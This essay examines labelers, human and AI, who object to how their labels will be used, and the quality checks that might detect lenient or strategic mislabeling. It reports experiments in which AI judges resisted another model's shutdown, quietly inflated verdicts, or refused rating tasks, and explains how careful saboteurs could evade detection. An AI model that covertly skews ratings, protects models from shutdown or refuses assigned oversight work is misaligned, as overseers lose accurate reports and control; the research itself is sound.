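Hiding names would help with some of these biases. In *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, Dietrich (2026) describes a system in which three models assess political statements and a fourth combines their scores. The fourth model currently sees the names of the other three, and Dietrich proposes removing them. This should reduce favoritism toward a maker, though Dietrich has not yet tested it. Removing names would help less with a preference for a familiar style. It would not affect the leniency in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, because the judges there never learned which model they were rating.

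### What developers tell an objecting model to do

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows open objection but not hidden resistance. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping. The document calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". It also tells Claude not to deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best.

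Under the safety rules, Claude should also not sabotage or secretly withhold effort on tasks that its legitimate overseers assign. It should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It should not help other AIs behave unsafely or undermine its overseers' ability to retrain or shut down AI systems. A judge that knowingly approved a harmful answer to save another model from retraining would break several of these rules.

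A rule against deception may not cover quiet leniency. If a judge's verdicts shift without any sign in its reasoning, as Gupta and colleagues report, the model may have nothing to disclose. A developer would have to find the shift by comparing ratings.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should ideally raise concerns before it starts a task rather than abandon it midway. If it stopped halfway through labeling a queue sorted by topic, the dataset would cover some topics and leave out others.

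The constitution does not require Claude to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, and lets it disagree strongly through legitimate channels. Anthropic also promises to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement. For a model doing thousands of ratings in an automated pipeline, a way to flag disagreement would matter more than permission to object, because there may be nobody reading what it writes.

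OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), instructs models to follow a chain of command when goals conflict. Under these rules, an instruction to a judge model from the company that runs the pipeline may carry more weight than one hidden in the answer the model is rating. OpenAI acknowledged in that version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. Written rules like these are evidence of what a developer wants, but experiments are needed to show whether its models comply.

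### Judges that refuse openly

Some models behaved like open objectors in the shutdown experiments. According to Dietrich, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the task in Potter and colleagues' tests, called the other model's shutdown "unethical" and argued that the model deserved an appeals process. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also names Claude Opus 4.5 and notes that models that refused sometimes treated the other agent as a sentient being.

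In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found refusals in a separate experiment on shutdown decisions with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some models worked around the shutdown, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied. Context had a large effect here too. When another model was part of the scenario, GPT-4o's rate of protecting itself rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

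Dietrich argues that a refusal with reasons leaves the people in charge able to act. They can consider the objection, change the instruction or give the job to another judge, whereas someone who receives an inflated score does not know there is a decision to make. But a model that overrides instructions on ethical grounds is harder to control. The replicators recorded refusals separately because refusals can also interfere with oversight. How much they interfere would depend on which other judges are available. A company with several independent judges loses little when one declines, but a company that relies on a single model might be unable to grade the systems it most needs to check.

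These refusals came from scenarios in which a low grade led directly to a shutdown, so they are weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary labeling or safety research. Refusals in ordinary labeling could also have other causes. For example, a model might decline to label a hateful post because the post is offensive, even if it has no objection to the filter. Anthropic's constitution treats some refusals as mistakes, such as when Claude misidentifies a request as harmful because of superficial features. Changing the stated use of the labels would help distinguish these causes, as it would with human labelers.

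Even an open refusal can be lost in data processing before anyone sees it. Suppose a judge receives 100 harmful answers, flags 60 as unsafe, passes 10 and declines to rate 30. The judge appears to catch 86% of harmful answers if the requester leaves out the refusals, but 60% if the software treats everything not marked "unsafe" as safe.

Gupta and colleagues' software had no category for refusals. It searched each response for a verdict, then for a numerical score, and sent any response that was still unclear to GPT-4o mini to classify as safe or unsafe. They report that this produced a verdict for all 18,240 judgments. If a judge had refused to rate an answer because of what would happen to the other model, the software could have recorded the refusal as an ordinary label.

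## What quality checks can detect

Leniency and false labels look like ordinary work, unlike an open refusal, so the requester has to use quality checks to find them. Most requesters choose those checks to catch people who aren't trying.

### How requesters judge the work

*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had commissioned data work for AI systems, 38 of them for research and 14 for commercial products. Nearly all had used Mechanical Turk. Students in a graduate course found the interviewees, partly through their own networks, so the group may not be typical.

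The requesters knew little about the people they hired. They worried about "bad actors", by which they mostly meant people who rushed or cheated to get paid. But one requester rejected work only when "someone deliberately tries to poison the data", and looked for bad work by reading through the submissions.

Many people who set tasks screened workers beforehand by their approval rating from earlier jobs, with minimums of 95%, 98% or 99%, or by the number of tasks they had completed, with minimums from 50 to 1,000. Afterwards they looked at typing speed, time spent and repetitive answers, such as option B every time. Some added attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Others compared workers' answers with the majority answer or with answers they had written themselves, and several relied on a gut reaction.

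An objector who works carefully could pass most of these checks. A skilled worker might fail them because, as Rothschild and colleagues point out, someone who draws boxes around objects all day will be faster than a requester who has tried it a few times.

Creators of published datasets don't seem to check much more thoroughly. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) covers 298 papers with datasets that people labeled or wrote. About 52% reported how often labelers agreed, 9% used control questions such as gold items, and 13% removed people who repeatedly did poor work. Only two papers used the Dawid and Skene model, a statistical method described below. The survey counts only the checks that papers mention, so others may have gone unreported.

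### Gold items

Suppose 10% of the posts in a queue violate the guideline. The table shows how five labelers would score, on average, on gold items picked at random from that queue and on a set where half the items are violations. The strategic labeler lies about only one topic, which accounts for a fifth of the violations.

| Labeler | Violations flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Score on random gold items | Score when half are violations |
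|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 97% | 94% |
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 94% | 79% |
| Strategic | 72% | 2% | 95% | 85% |
| Careless, passes everything | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Careless, clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With random gold items and a pass mark of 90%, the requester would catch only the person who clicks at random. With the balanced set and the same pass mark, everyone except the ordinary labeler would fail on average. Counting missed violations separately from false alarms would also show that the lenient labeler's errors are mostly missed violations.

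Detecting labelers who leave many violations unflagged doesn't require a very large test. Suppose the requester includes 20 violations in the test and investigates anyone who flags 14 or fewer. The requester would then investigate about 87% of labelers who flag violations 60% of the time, and about 1% of those who flag them 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the gold items are as difficult as the rest of the queue. Requesters have a reason to choose easier ones, because they need answers that nobody can reasonably dispute. A quietly lenient labeler would flag the easy violations and pass the test. Adding close cases would help only where the guideline settles them. Otherwise, the requester would be penalizing people for reading the rules differently.

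A strategic labeler may also pass by recognizing the gold items, perhaps with a tool like the browser add-on that some crowdworkers called cheating. Even if they don't recognize them, only about four of the 20 violations would concern the topic they lie about, so the requester would have to suspect that topic in advance and add more items about it.

### Agreement with other labelers

Labelers can be compared with one another without known answers, but the usual measures can mislead when violations are rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives the example of 100 posts, one of them hateful. One labeler flags only that post and the other flags nothing. They agree on 99% of the posts, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. A reviewer who saw only the percentage would probably miss the second labeler's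 failure, and a kappa of zero makes the first labeler's correct work look unreliable too.

Labelers who share a bias can also agree with each other more than ordinary labelers do. Two ordinary labelers from the table, making errors independently, would have a kappa of about 0.72. Two lenient labelers who passed the same 40% of violations would have a kappa of about 0.75. A requester who kept the pair with the higher agreement would keep the lenient pair. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two people who always choose the wrong one of two labels and therefore agree perfectly.

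A simpler check is to compare how often each labeler flags something. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether items contained stigma fell to 39% in a round that included a new labeler. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning labelers. The gap shows whose labels caused the drop, but not whether the newcomer misunderstood the task or noticed things the others had missed.

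A labeler who flags unusually few posts could be lenient, strategic, or careless enough to pass everything. Comparing labelers' flag rates is fair only if the requester assigns posts at random, because someone whose queue is mostly sports chat will flag fewer posts than someone who gets arguments about immigration.

### Repeated items

Showing labelers the same item more than once can expose random clicking, but it would not distinguish Ana from Ben. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that this check is especially valuable for subjective tasks, where a person can be consistent without agreeing with anyone else. Its researchers knew of no earlier hate speech dataset that had used it.

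*Consistency is Key* found that honest labelers change many of their answers when they see contested items again. Identifying even a random clicker with much confidence therefore takes a few dozen repeated items. A careless labeler who passes everything would give the same answer every time, so repeated items would not expose them.

Repeated items make random sabotage harder to hide. Suppose a labeler deliberately mislabels a random 40% of violations to avoid an obvious pattern. Unless they remember their earlier answers, they will label a repeated violation the same way only 52% of the time, while staying consistent on harmless posts. The requester would notice the inconsistency but might reasonably conclude that the labeler found violations hard to judge.

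### Estimating each labeler's error rates

Doctors who take a patient's history sometimes record different answers, and there may be no way to find out which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway. Their model works for data labeling too. For a hate speech filter, it gives each labeler a small table like this one for the lenient labeler:

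| True status of the post | Labeler flags it | Labeler passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 60% | 40% |
| Harmless | 2% | 98% |

The requester doesn't know the true status of the posts, so a computer estimates it together with the tables:

1. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote on each post.
2. It treats that guess as correct and calculates how often each labeler flags violations and harmless posts. It also calculates what share of all posts are violations.
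3. It uses those figures to work out a new probability that each post is a violation.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results hardly change.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of posts are violations, and a labeler flags a share $s$ of violations and a share $f$ of harmless posts, then a flag from that labeler means

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

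If 10% of posts are violations, a flag from the lenient labeler raises the probability that a post is a violation to $0.06/(0.06+0.018)$, or 77%, and a pass lowers it to 4%. But if a labeler flags half of the violations and half of the harmless posts, the probability stays at 10% whether they flag a post or pass it.

The model can therefore correct for a consistent lean, but it can't recover information from guesses. If one ordinary labeler flags a post and another passes it, the probability of a violation is about 34%. If an ordinary labeler flags it and the lenient labeler passes it, the probability is about 67%, because the model gives the lenient labeler's pass less weight.

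The correction can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three labelers choose the first of two categories. Once the model allows for their error rates and for how rare that category is, the probability that they are right is only 11%.

A labeler who deliberately mislabeled every post would also be useful, since the requester could reverse the labels, so a saboteur who understood the model would do better to guess at random. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence of adversarial labeling in any dataset they had collected.

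Ana and Ben would have the same table because it doesn't include a motive. The basic model also applies the same error rates to every violation, even though a lenient labeler may catch all the obvious ones and miss most of the borderline ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) presents a model that allows for differences between items.

### Measuring severity on a scale

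A related approach gives each labeler a single number for how readily they flag things. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used it on 50,070 comments and 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. For a yes-or-no question, the model is

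$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \theta - \delta - \alpha$$

where $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how extreme a comment must be to earn a yes to that question, and $\alpha$ is the labeler's "severity". The term is confusing, because a higher severity here means that the person says yes less often. If a typical labeler has a 50% chance of flagging a comment, someone one point higher has a 27% chance.

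Kennedy and colleagues had each worker rate only 26 comments. Six came from a set that many people rated, and the researchers assigned the rest in overlapping batches. This let them compare workers who had no comments in common and adjust the hate scores for how severely each person rated. They argue that labelers don't need to agree with one another as long as each applies a consistent standard.

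The same model can show whether a labeler is lenient only about certain subjects. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine AI models that rated comments about 14 identity groups. In 82 of the 126 combinations of AI model and group, the AI model's standard for that group differed significantly from its usual one. For example, all nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. But each AI model rated thousands of comments, and one person's ratings of 26 comments would rarely be enough to show a bias about a single topic.

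### When most labelers lean the same way

These models infer the truth from the labels, so they can fail when many people make the same mistake. Suppose ten people label the same 1,000 posts, of which 70 are openly abusive, 30 contain veiled abuse and 900 are harmless. All ten label the openly abusive and harmless posts correctly. Seven dislike the filter and pass all the veiled abuse, while the other three flag it.

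The labels could mean either that the 30 disputed posts are violations and seven people made 210 errors between them, or that the posts are harmless and three people made 90. The Dawid and Skene model would assign a higher probability to the second explanation. It would estimate that the seven objectors made no errors and that the other three wrongly flag about 3% of harmless posts, and it would classify the veiled abuse as harmless.

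The severity model has a similar weakness because it measures labelers relative to one another. If everyone became more lenient by the same amount, the comments would look less hateful and nobody would stand out. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the Dawid and Skene model can't distinguish true labels from deliberately false ones when too many labelers are adversarial. Labels from outside the group would help. In the example, if experts labeled a few dozen posts containing veiled abuse, the seven objectors would no longer look perfect.

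### Searching for adversaries

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a way to find people with unusual labels without assuming a particular kind of error. When labelers disagree about an item, each side splits a one-point penalty equally among its members. If four people pass a post and one flags it, the person who flagged it gets a full point and the others get a quarter each. The people with the highest average penalties are the suspects.

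A group can dilute these penalties by voting together. A second version of the algorithm assigns each side's whole point to one person on that side, chosen to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. This version holds up better against coordinated attacks, but both versions depend on honest workers being in the majority.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets with known answers. The second version improved the accuracy of majority voting by an average of 3.7%. In one dataset, about whether documents were relevant to a topic, removing two of 68 workers raised accuracy from 74.3% to 80.5%. In another, about whether one sentence followed from another, removing three of 164 workers raised accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.5%. These are the best results from removing between one and ten workers, and a requester without the true answers wouldn't know how many to remove.

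Better accuracy doesn't show that the removed workers meant harm. Some had given nearly every item the same label, and others' labels were unrelated to the truth. Six were accurate on only one of the two labels, as a lenient labeler would be. Four of these six had judged whether tweets were positive or negative, and Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that such workers may have had a different view of a subjective task.

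The researchers also simulated 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, and removed ten. When the adversaries answered at random, 89% to 94% of the removed workers were either adversaries or honest people with low accuracy. When the adversaries always gave the same label, as an objector who passes everything would, the figure was 70% to 77%. Removing ten workers at random would have given a figure of nearly 50%, because many of the honest workers also had low accuracy.

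Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a group of careful adversaries can avoid detection by making their labels indistinguishable from those of an equally large group of honest workers. The adversaries need to know the honest workers' labels to do this, but most objectors don't know them.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a method for estimating error rates even if almost half the workers coordinate their false labels. But the method assumes that the other workers make independent mistakes and are equally likely to be wrong on every item. Hate speech data would not fit those assumptions well, because honest people tend to miss the same veiled insults.

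### Removing people who sincerely disagree

Filters that flag unusual labels can also remove people with unusual opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets that still included the work of suspected spammers. In the first, 123 people rated 350 items for an AI safety dataset, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 as spammers. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork, and 40 were suspected spammers.

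On the worker survey, none of the filters classified people more accurately than a rule that treated everyone as genuine. On the safety ratings, two filters did slightly better than that rule, and they did best when they removed only 2% to 4% of people. When they removed more, they tended to discard genuine labelers who disagreed with the others. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5%, because beyond that point all three filters moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine labelers.

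The filters worked poorly partly because they treat randomness as the main sign of spam. Most of the suspected spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. When the researchers simulated people who always gave the most common answer, the two filters that rely on agreement failed to detect them. An objector who marks every post "not hateful" might escape for the same reason if most of the posts are harmless, while someone who sincerely finds more posts hateful than others do gets removed.

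The evidence is limited because Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their requirements. The spammers in those two were only suspected, and some may have been genuine labelers.

Sincere dissenters may greatly outnumber saboteurs, who mislabel strategically. Suppose a project has 20 saboteurs and 100 sincere dissenters whose labels look similar. A filter that catches 80% of each group would remove 16 saboteurs and 80 sincere dissenters.

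A model that is given each labeler's group can avoid some of these mistakes. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 labelers, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each group had its own correct answer to some of the 500 items, and every labeler gave random answers some of the time. As the groups disagreed about more items, five standard methods, including the Dawid and Skene model, got worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group, and it recovered most of them.

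NUTMEG requires each labeler's group as input and treats a group's shared answer as sincere. If objectors belonged mostly to one group and gave the same false labels, the model would preserve those labels as that group's view. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping people by their labeling behavior as an alternative, but a requester who did this could unknowingly create a group of objectors.

### Randomly varying the stated purpose

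The most direct way to check whether the stated purpose affects labels is the randomized test outlined earlier, in which two groups label the same posts under the same guideline but are told different uses for the labels. Nobody has to label everything twice, as Ana and Ben had to, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, opinions and carelessness. If the groups' labels differ enough, the stated purpose is probably the cause.

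Such a test needs a lot of labels. Suppose one group flags 30% of posts and the requester wants to be able to detect a fall to 27% in the other. If the requester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of labels in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.27 \times 0.73]}{(0.30 - 0.27)^2} \approx 3{,}500$$

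Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many.

The formula treats every label as independent, but one person's labels tend to share that person's leniency or strictness. If each person labels $m$ posts and the correlation between their labels is $\rho$, the requester has to multiply the total by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person labels 50 posts and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.05, the study needs 3.45 times as many labels as it would if all labels were independent. Each group would need about 12,000 labels from roughly 240 people. Recruiting more people to label fewer posts each would reduce the total number of labels needed.

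Choosing the right posts can reduce the number of labels needed much further. Suppose leniency affects only close cases, which make up a fifth of the queue. An overall fall of three percentage points would then mean a 15-point fall on the close cases, say from 50% to 35%. Detecting that would take about 170 independent labels per group. The requester would have to identify the close cases beforehand, perhaps from earlier disagreements, and include some clear violations to check for strategic mislabeling.

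A fall in the share of items flagged from 30% to 27% could mean that every labeler became slightly more lenient or that a tenth of them stopped flagging anything. The requester could estimate each labeler's error rates or severity to see which was more likely. But comparing the groups wouldn't prove that any particular labeler had changed their labels because of the purpose, since nobody would know how that person would have labeled in the other group.

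Opposite reactions could also cancel out in the average. If opponents of the filter became more lenient and supporters became stricter, the two groups might flag the same share of posts. Asking for people's opinions beforehand, as Burbano did, would help reveal this. The requester should also ask afterwards what people thought the labels were for, because a test that finds no difference means little if nobody read or believed the description.

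The test is much easier to run with AI models, because the same model can serve in both groups. Sachdeva and Boudol made a similar comparison when they reversed the order of the questions and estimated each model's severity again. Most of the nine models became less likely to give hateful ratings, four of them significantly. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings fell by almost half. Since a change unrelated to purpose can have such a large effect, a test of purpose would need several neutral versions of the prompt for comparison.

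### False purposes and true ones

The easiest way to run this test with people is to lie to one group. A requester could tell that group its labels are for a study of language when they are for a police surveillance system. But some of those labelers might have refused to help the police, and the lie would take that choice away. Kauffman stopped working for GeoHIVE on only a suspicion of a similar use.

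Lying in the other direction is less serious but can still do harm. If the requester falsely says that the police will use the labels, some people may worry about what they have contributed to, and others may give up paid work for no reason.

University researchers who deceive participants usually need approval from an ethics board and have to explain the deception afterwards. They could also let participants withdraw their labels at that point. A company testing its own labelers may face no such review, but it has a practical reason not to lie. Labelers talk to one another, and if they discovered that one stated purpose was false, they might not believe the next one, which would make later tests less reliable.

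A better option is to make both purposes true. The requester could use one group's labels only for the filter and the other's only for a real study of language. No labeler would work toward a purpose they hadn't accepted, though the requester would have to pay for labels it couldn't use in its filter.

If all the labels have several uses, the requester could tell every labeler about all the uses before they accept the work, then randomly vary which use the task screen mentions. This wouldn't deceive anyone, but both groups would know about the disputed use, so the test would measure only the effect of a reminder. Telling only one group about the disputed use would probably produce a larger difference between the groups. Everything the requester said would still be true, but the other group would be helping to build something they hadn't agreed to.

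## How to treat objectors and their labels

A requester who finds that a labeler's answers lean one way has to decide what to do with the labels and how to treat the labeler. The first decision depends on what the data are for, and the second on the labeler's motives and what the requester told and promised them. A requester can replace bad labels without punishing anyone, and can keep the good labels of someone who leaves.

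Statistical checks provide little evidence of why labelers gave unusual answers, and can flag more sincere dissenters than saboteurs. An unusual result may justify having someone else review the labels, but not closing accounts or withholding pay. The *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and campaigners, advise AI developers to pay for all completed work except in cases of "obvious abuse or fraud". Proven strategic mislabeling might count as fraud, but unusual answers alone don't prove it.

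### Options for a doubtful label

| Option | When it is justified | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The guideline asks for personal views or leaves the case open, and the label seems sincere | The system learns a false answer if the label was insincere |
| Correct it statistically | The labeler's lean is steady, and the requester has trustworthy answers to measure it against | The correction can't show which individual labels were wrong |
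| Reweight it | The pool contains too few or too many people of some kind | The results depend more heavily on fewer people |
| Relabel the item | The guideline settles the answer, and the requester knows which items are suspect | New labels cost money, and the new labelers may share the lean |
| Drop it | The label is random or known to be false, and a replacement isn't worth the cost | The dataset may lose most of its labels on one topic |

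Dropping an objector's labels often removes more of them than necessary. Suppose someone labeled 2,000 posts honestly except for the 40 about immigration. Dropping all of that person's labels would waste 1,960 good ones. Asking three other people to label the 40 posts, at 10 cents a label, would cost $12.

Reweighting means counting some people's labels more than others'. A requester who wants to represent a population should base the weights on who the labelers are. Giving people less weight because they disagree has much the same effect as removing them, though to a lesser degree.

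### What the labelers are there to do

The right option also depends on why the requester is asking people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers who help train chatbots. In the extension model, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, they provide information about facts or what a community thinks. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it will affect.

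Suppose five labelers review a chatbot's joke about a religion. Four accept it and the fifth, Mia, rejects it.

| Role of the labelers | What Mia's answer is | What the requester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A possible mistake about company policy | Check the policy, and overrule Mia if it allows the joke |
| Evidence about a fact, such as whether the joke misstates a belief | One reading that could be right or wrong | Consider what Mia knows about the religion, and ask more people who know it well |
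| Evidence about a community's views | A sign that some people reject the joke | Keep the answer and record that 20% rejected it |
| Authority | A vote | Count it under the agreed rule, even if the designers disagree |

Removing labelers who keep disagreeing with the designers makes sense only in the first case. Coyne's example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes that project under the evidence model.

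When labelers are supposed to provide evidence, removing dissenters defeats the purpose. If three doctors independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with 80% accuracy, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If the requester discards every answer that differs from the first doctor's, the result is right only 80% of the time, the same as asking the first doctor alone. When the aim is to measure a community's views, removing Mia lowers the estimated share who reject the joke from 20% to zero.

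Under the authority model, removing dissenters would be like expelling the opposition from a parliament. Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for pipelines whose parts work against each other in this way. A company that removes dissenters and then presents the result as the public's choice also makes itself look less responsible for the system than it is.

Now suppose Mia thinks the joke is fine but rejects it to make the chatbot less useful. Under the extension model, her label is wrong if company policy allows the joke, regardless of her motive. Under the evidence model, her answer is false testimony, and the requester should replace it if they have good reason to believe it is false.

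The authority model is harder to apply to Mia, because voters don't lose their votes for voting tactically. If labelers are asked whether the chatbot should be able to tell such jokes, opposition to the chatbot may even be a relevant reason to say no. But Coyne argues that labelers' discretion has limits, and a labeler asked whether the joke is harmful must still give a reasonable view of harm.

Coyne suggests choosing the model separately for each kind of question. The extension model suits a chatbot's tone, because the company is entitled to choose its style. The evidence model suits medication doses, which call for expert knowledge, and offensiveness, which calls for a picture of the community's standards. The authority model suits politically disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Instructions need to make the labelers' role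 clear, or some will follow company policy while others give their own opinions.

The authority model rarely describes current practice because it requires a representative group of labelers and a company that agrees to be bound by their decisions, and most projects have neither. Even then, the labelers would have authority only over the question they were asked. Mia could vote on the joke, but her vote would not decide whether the company should build the chatbot. Labelers who object to the system itself need another way to raise that objection.

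### Telling labelers the purpose

According to the Partnership on AI's *Good Instructions Checklist for Data Enrichment Projects* (2022), instructions should always include "context of how this data will be used". In a 2021 white paper, the Partnership asked clients to explain the purpose only "to the extent possible", which a secretive client could satisfy by revealing very little. The paper also recommended that consent forms and confidentiality agreements explain how the results will be used.

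For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks with sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven in universities. The interviews were about warning workers of distressing material rather than objections to a system's purpose, but the decisions are similar. Some designers wrote explicit warnings, others thought an honest task description was enough, and one relied partly on keywords such as "toxicity". One designer's company had a disclosure policy, but "there would be no consequences" for ignoring it.

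Several designers worried that telling workers too much would affect the data. A warning might prime workers to look for certain problems, or put off people whose views the project needed. Two said extensive screening or disclosure could shrink the pool of workers. One academic described using vague wording, such as asking for opinions about a computer system, when the task was about sensitive concerns.

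Others thought disclosure improved the data. One had seen more short, vague answers when warnings were inadequate. Qian and colleagues recorded these beliefs but did not compare labels from tasks with and without warnings, so we can't tell from the interviews which side is right.

The experiments described earlier suggest that the effect of telling labelers the purpose of their work depends on the purpose. Saying that the work was for medical research attracted a few more workers, while saying that it would help the opposing campaign put many students off. Requesters therefore have the most to lose from disclosure when their purpose is unpopular, which is also when labelers have the most reason to want to know it.

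Labelers who learn the purpose and stay may also become more lenient. Requesters can limit this by explaining the purpose fully before people accept the work, then showing only the guideline on the labeling screen. Labelers can still make an informed choice, without a reminder of the purpose beside every close case. Some will remember it anyway, so the requester should check the labels for bias.

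### Leaving without losing money

An opt-out is of little use to labelers who can't afford to take it. One designer interviewed by Qian and colleagues asked workers before the task whether they wanted to continue and let them withdraw without penalty. Another promised workers that quitting midway would not count against them, but they would lose their pay if they quit. Under that policy, someone who stopped 40 minutes into an hour-long task paying $12 would lose $8 for work already done.

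Even labelers who are paid for the time they have already spent may not be able to afford to leave a project. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), doctoral student Zach Robertson explains that labelers who depend on this income often feel they can't choose another project, because disturbing work may pay best. His team recommended letting people move to less toxic projects and offering resources to those who feel compelled to do damaging work. Letting objectors opt out without penalty would mean paying them for the time already spent, leaving their ratings unchanged, and offering them other work at similar pay.

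Letting unwilling labelers leave with pay for their time can cost less than keeping them. If 20 people leave after half an hour at $15 an hour, their pay comes to $150. If they stay and the requester later has to replace 500 labels from each of them at 10 cents a label, the replacements cost $1,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of recruiting and training new labelers, which could be much higher for specialized work. It also assumes that the objectors would have given bad labels, and many would not. Stoppages are expensive too. DataWorks had a reserve budget for periods without client work, according to DiSalvo and colleagues, but many small firms may not have one.

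### Who remains after objectors leave

Opt-outs can change the labels even if everyone who stays labels the same way as before. Imagine a pool of 100 people judging borderline posts for a hate speech filter. Sixty accept the filter and flag 60% of the posts, 20 object mildly and flag 40%, and 20 object strongly and flag 20%.

| People in the pool | Average share of borderline posts flagged |
|---|---|
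| All 100 | 48% |
| After the 20 strong objectors leave | 55% |
| After all 40 objectors leave | 60% |

A majority vote can magnify the change. If the requester assigns three labelers to each post at random, and all the posts are equally difficult, the majority flags about 47% of posts with the full pool and 65% after all the objectors leave. The filter would learn a stricter standard, although the guideline and the posts were the same.

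If only the strong objectors leave, the requester could count each remaining objector's labels twice. This lowers the average from 55% to 52%, not to the original 48%, because the mild objectors who stayed flag more posts than the strong objectors who left. It also makes the average less precise, roughly as if the pool had 71 people instead of 80. If every objector leaves, the requester has no objectors' labels to count twice.

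The requester also has to know who objects. It could ask before announcing the opt-out, but people may not answer honestly if they think they could lose work over their answers. An independent survey firm could collect the answers and give the requester only the weights.

But the original 48% may not be the right target. If the requester wants to measure what a community finds hateful, as in Coyne's evidence model, losing the objectors' sincere opinions makes the data worse. If the requester wants labelers to apply a detailed policy, as in the extension model, and the objectors were ignoring it, the data improve when they leave.

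Higher pay would probably keep some objectors in the pool, judging by Carpenter and Gong's experiment. But pay doesn't remove the objection, and people who stay only for the money may still be lenient. Objectors who leave will also tend to be those who can afford to, so the remaining pool may differ in income as well as opinion.

### Objecting without changing the label

Labelers who want to stay need a way to object without giving a false answer. The DataWorks client added a "concerning" option to its form, but a similar option could skew the data in a larger project. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts violate the guideline, and labelers choose "concerning" for 40 of the violations and 10 harmless posts. If the requester drops those 50 posts, the share of violations in the data falls from 10% to about 6%. A separate checkbox would avoid this by letting labelers answer the question and raise a concern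 about the same post.

Labelers also need someone to contact, because a checkbox beside a post is a poor place to object to the whole project. Partnership on AI recommends clear ways for workers to report concerns. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) is a draft list of questions for companies to discuss with labeling vendors, including who will run the grievance process and how it will protect workers' privacy. An outside organization may be a better choice than a vendor that fears losing the client.

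Existing feedback forms can miss the people with the strongest objections, so a requester who gets no objections may have made it hard to object. One designer told Qian and colleagues that the platform showed its form only to workers who finished the task. Another adapted a survey tool so that a form appeared when someone tried to leave early. A third had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints.

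The remaining option is to limit what the requester can do with the data, as the DataWorks client agreed to. A contract could make these limits easier to enforce by requiring later buyers to accept them and allowing an outside audit. Labelers would also need to hear about proposed new uses before the data change hands. These conditions could lower the data's resale value, so many requesters would probably resist them.

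### Current guidance and legal protection

Partnership on AI's 2024 draft vendor guidance includes questions about whether workers can refuse a sudden change in hours without repercussions and how they can move to a different project. Neither the draft nor the organization's 2022 guidelines include a question about whether workers can refuse a project because of its purpose. By comparison, Anthropic's rules for Claude explicitly allow the model to decline work it finds morally abhorrent. In *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*, Partnership on AI has since announced a final version of the vendor guidance and a template for public reporting on labeling practices.

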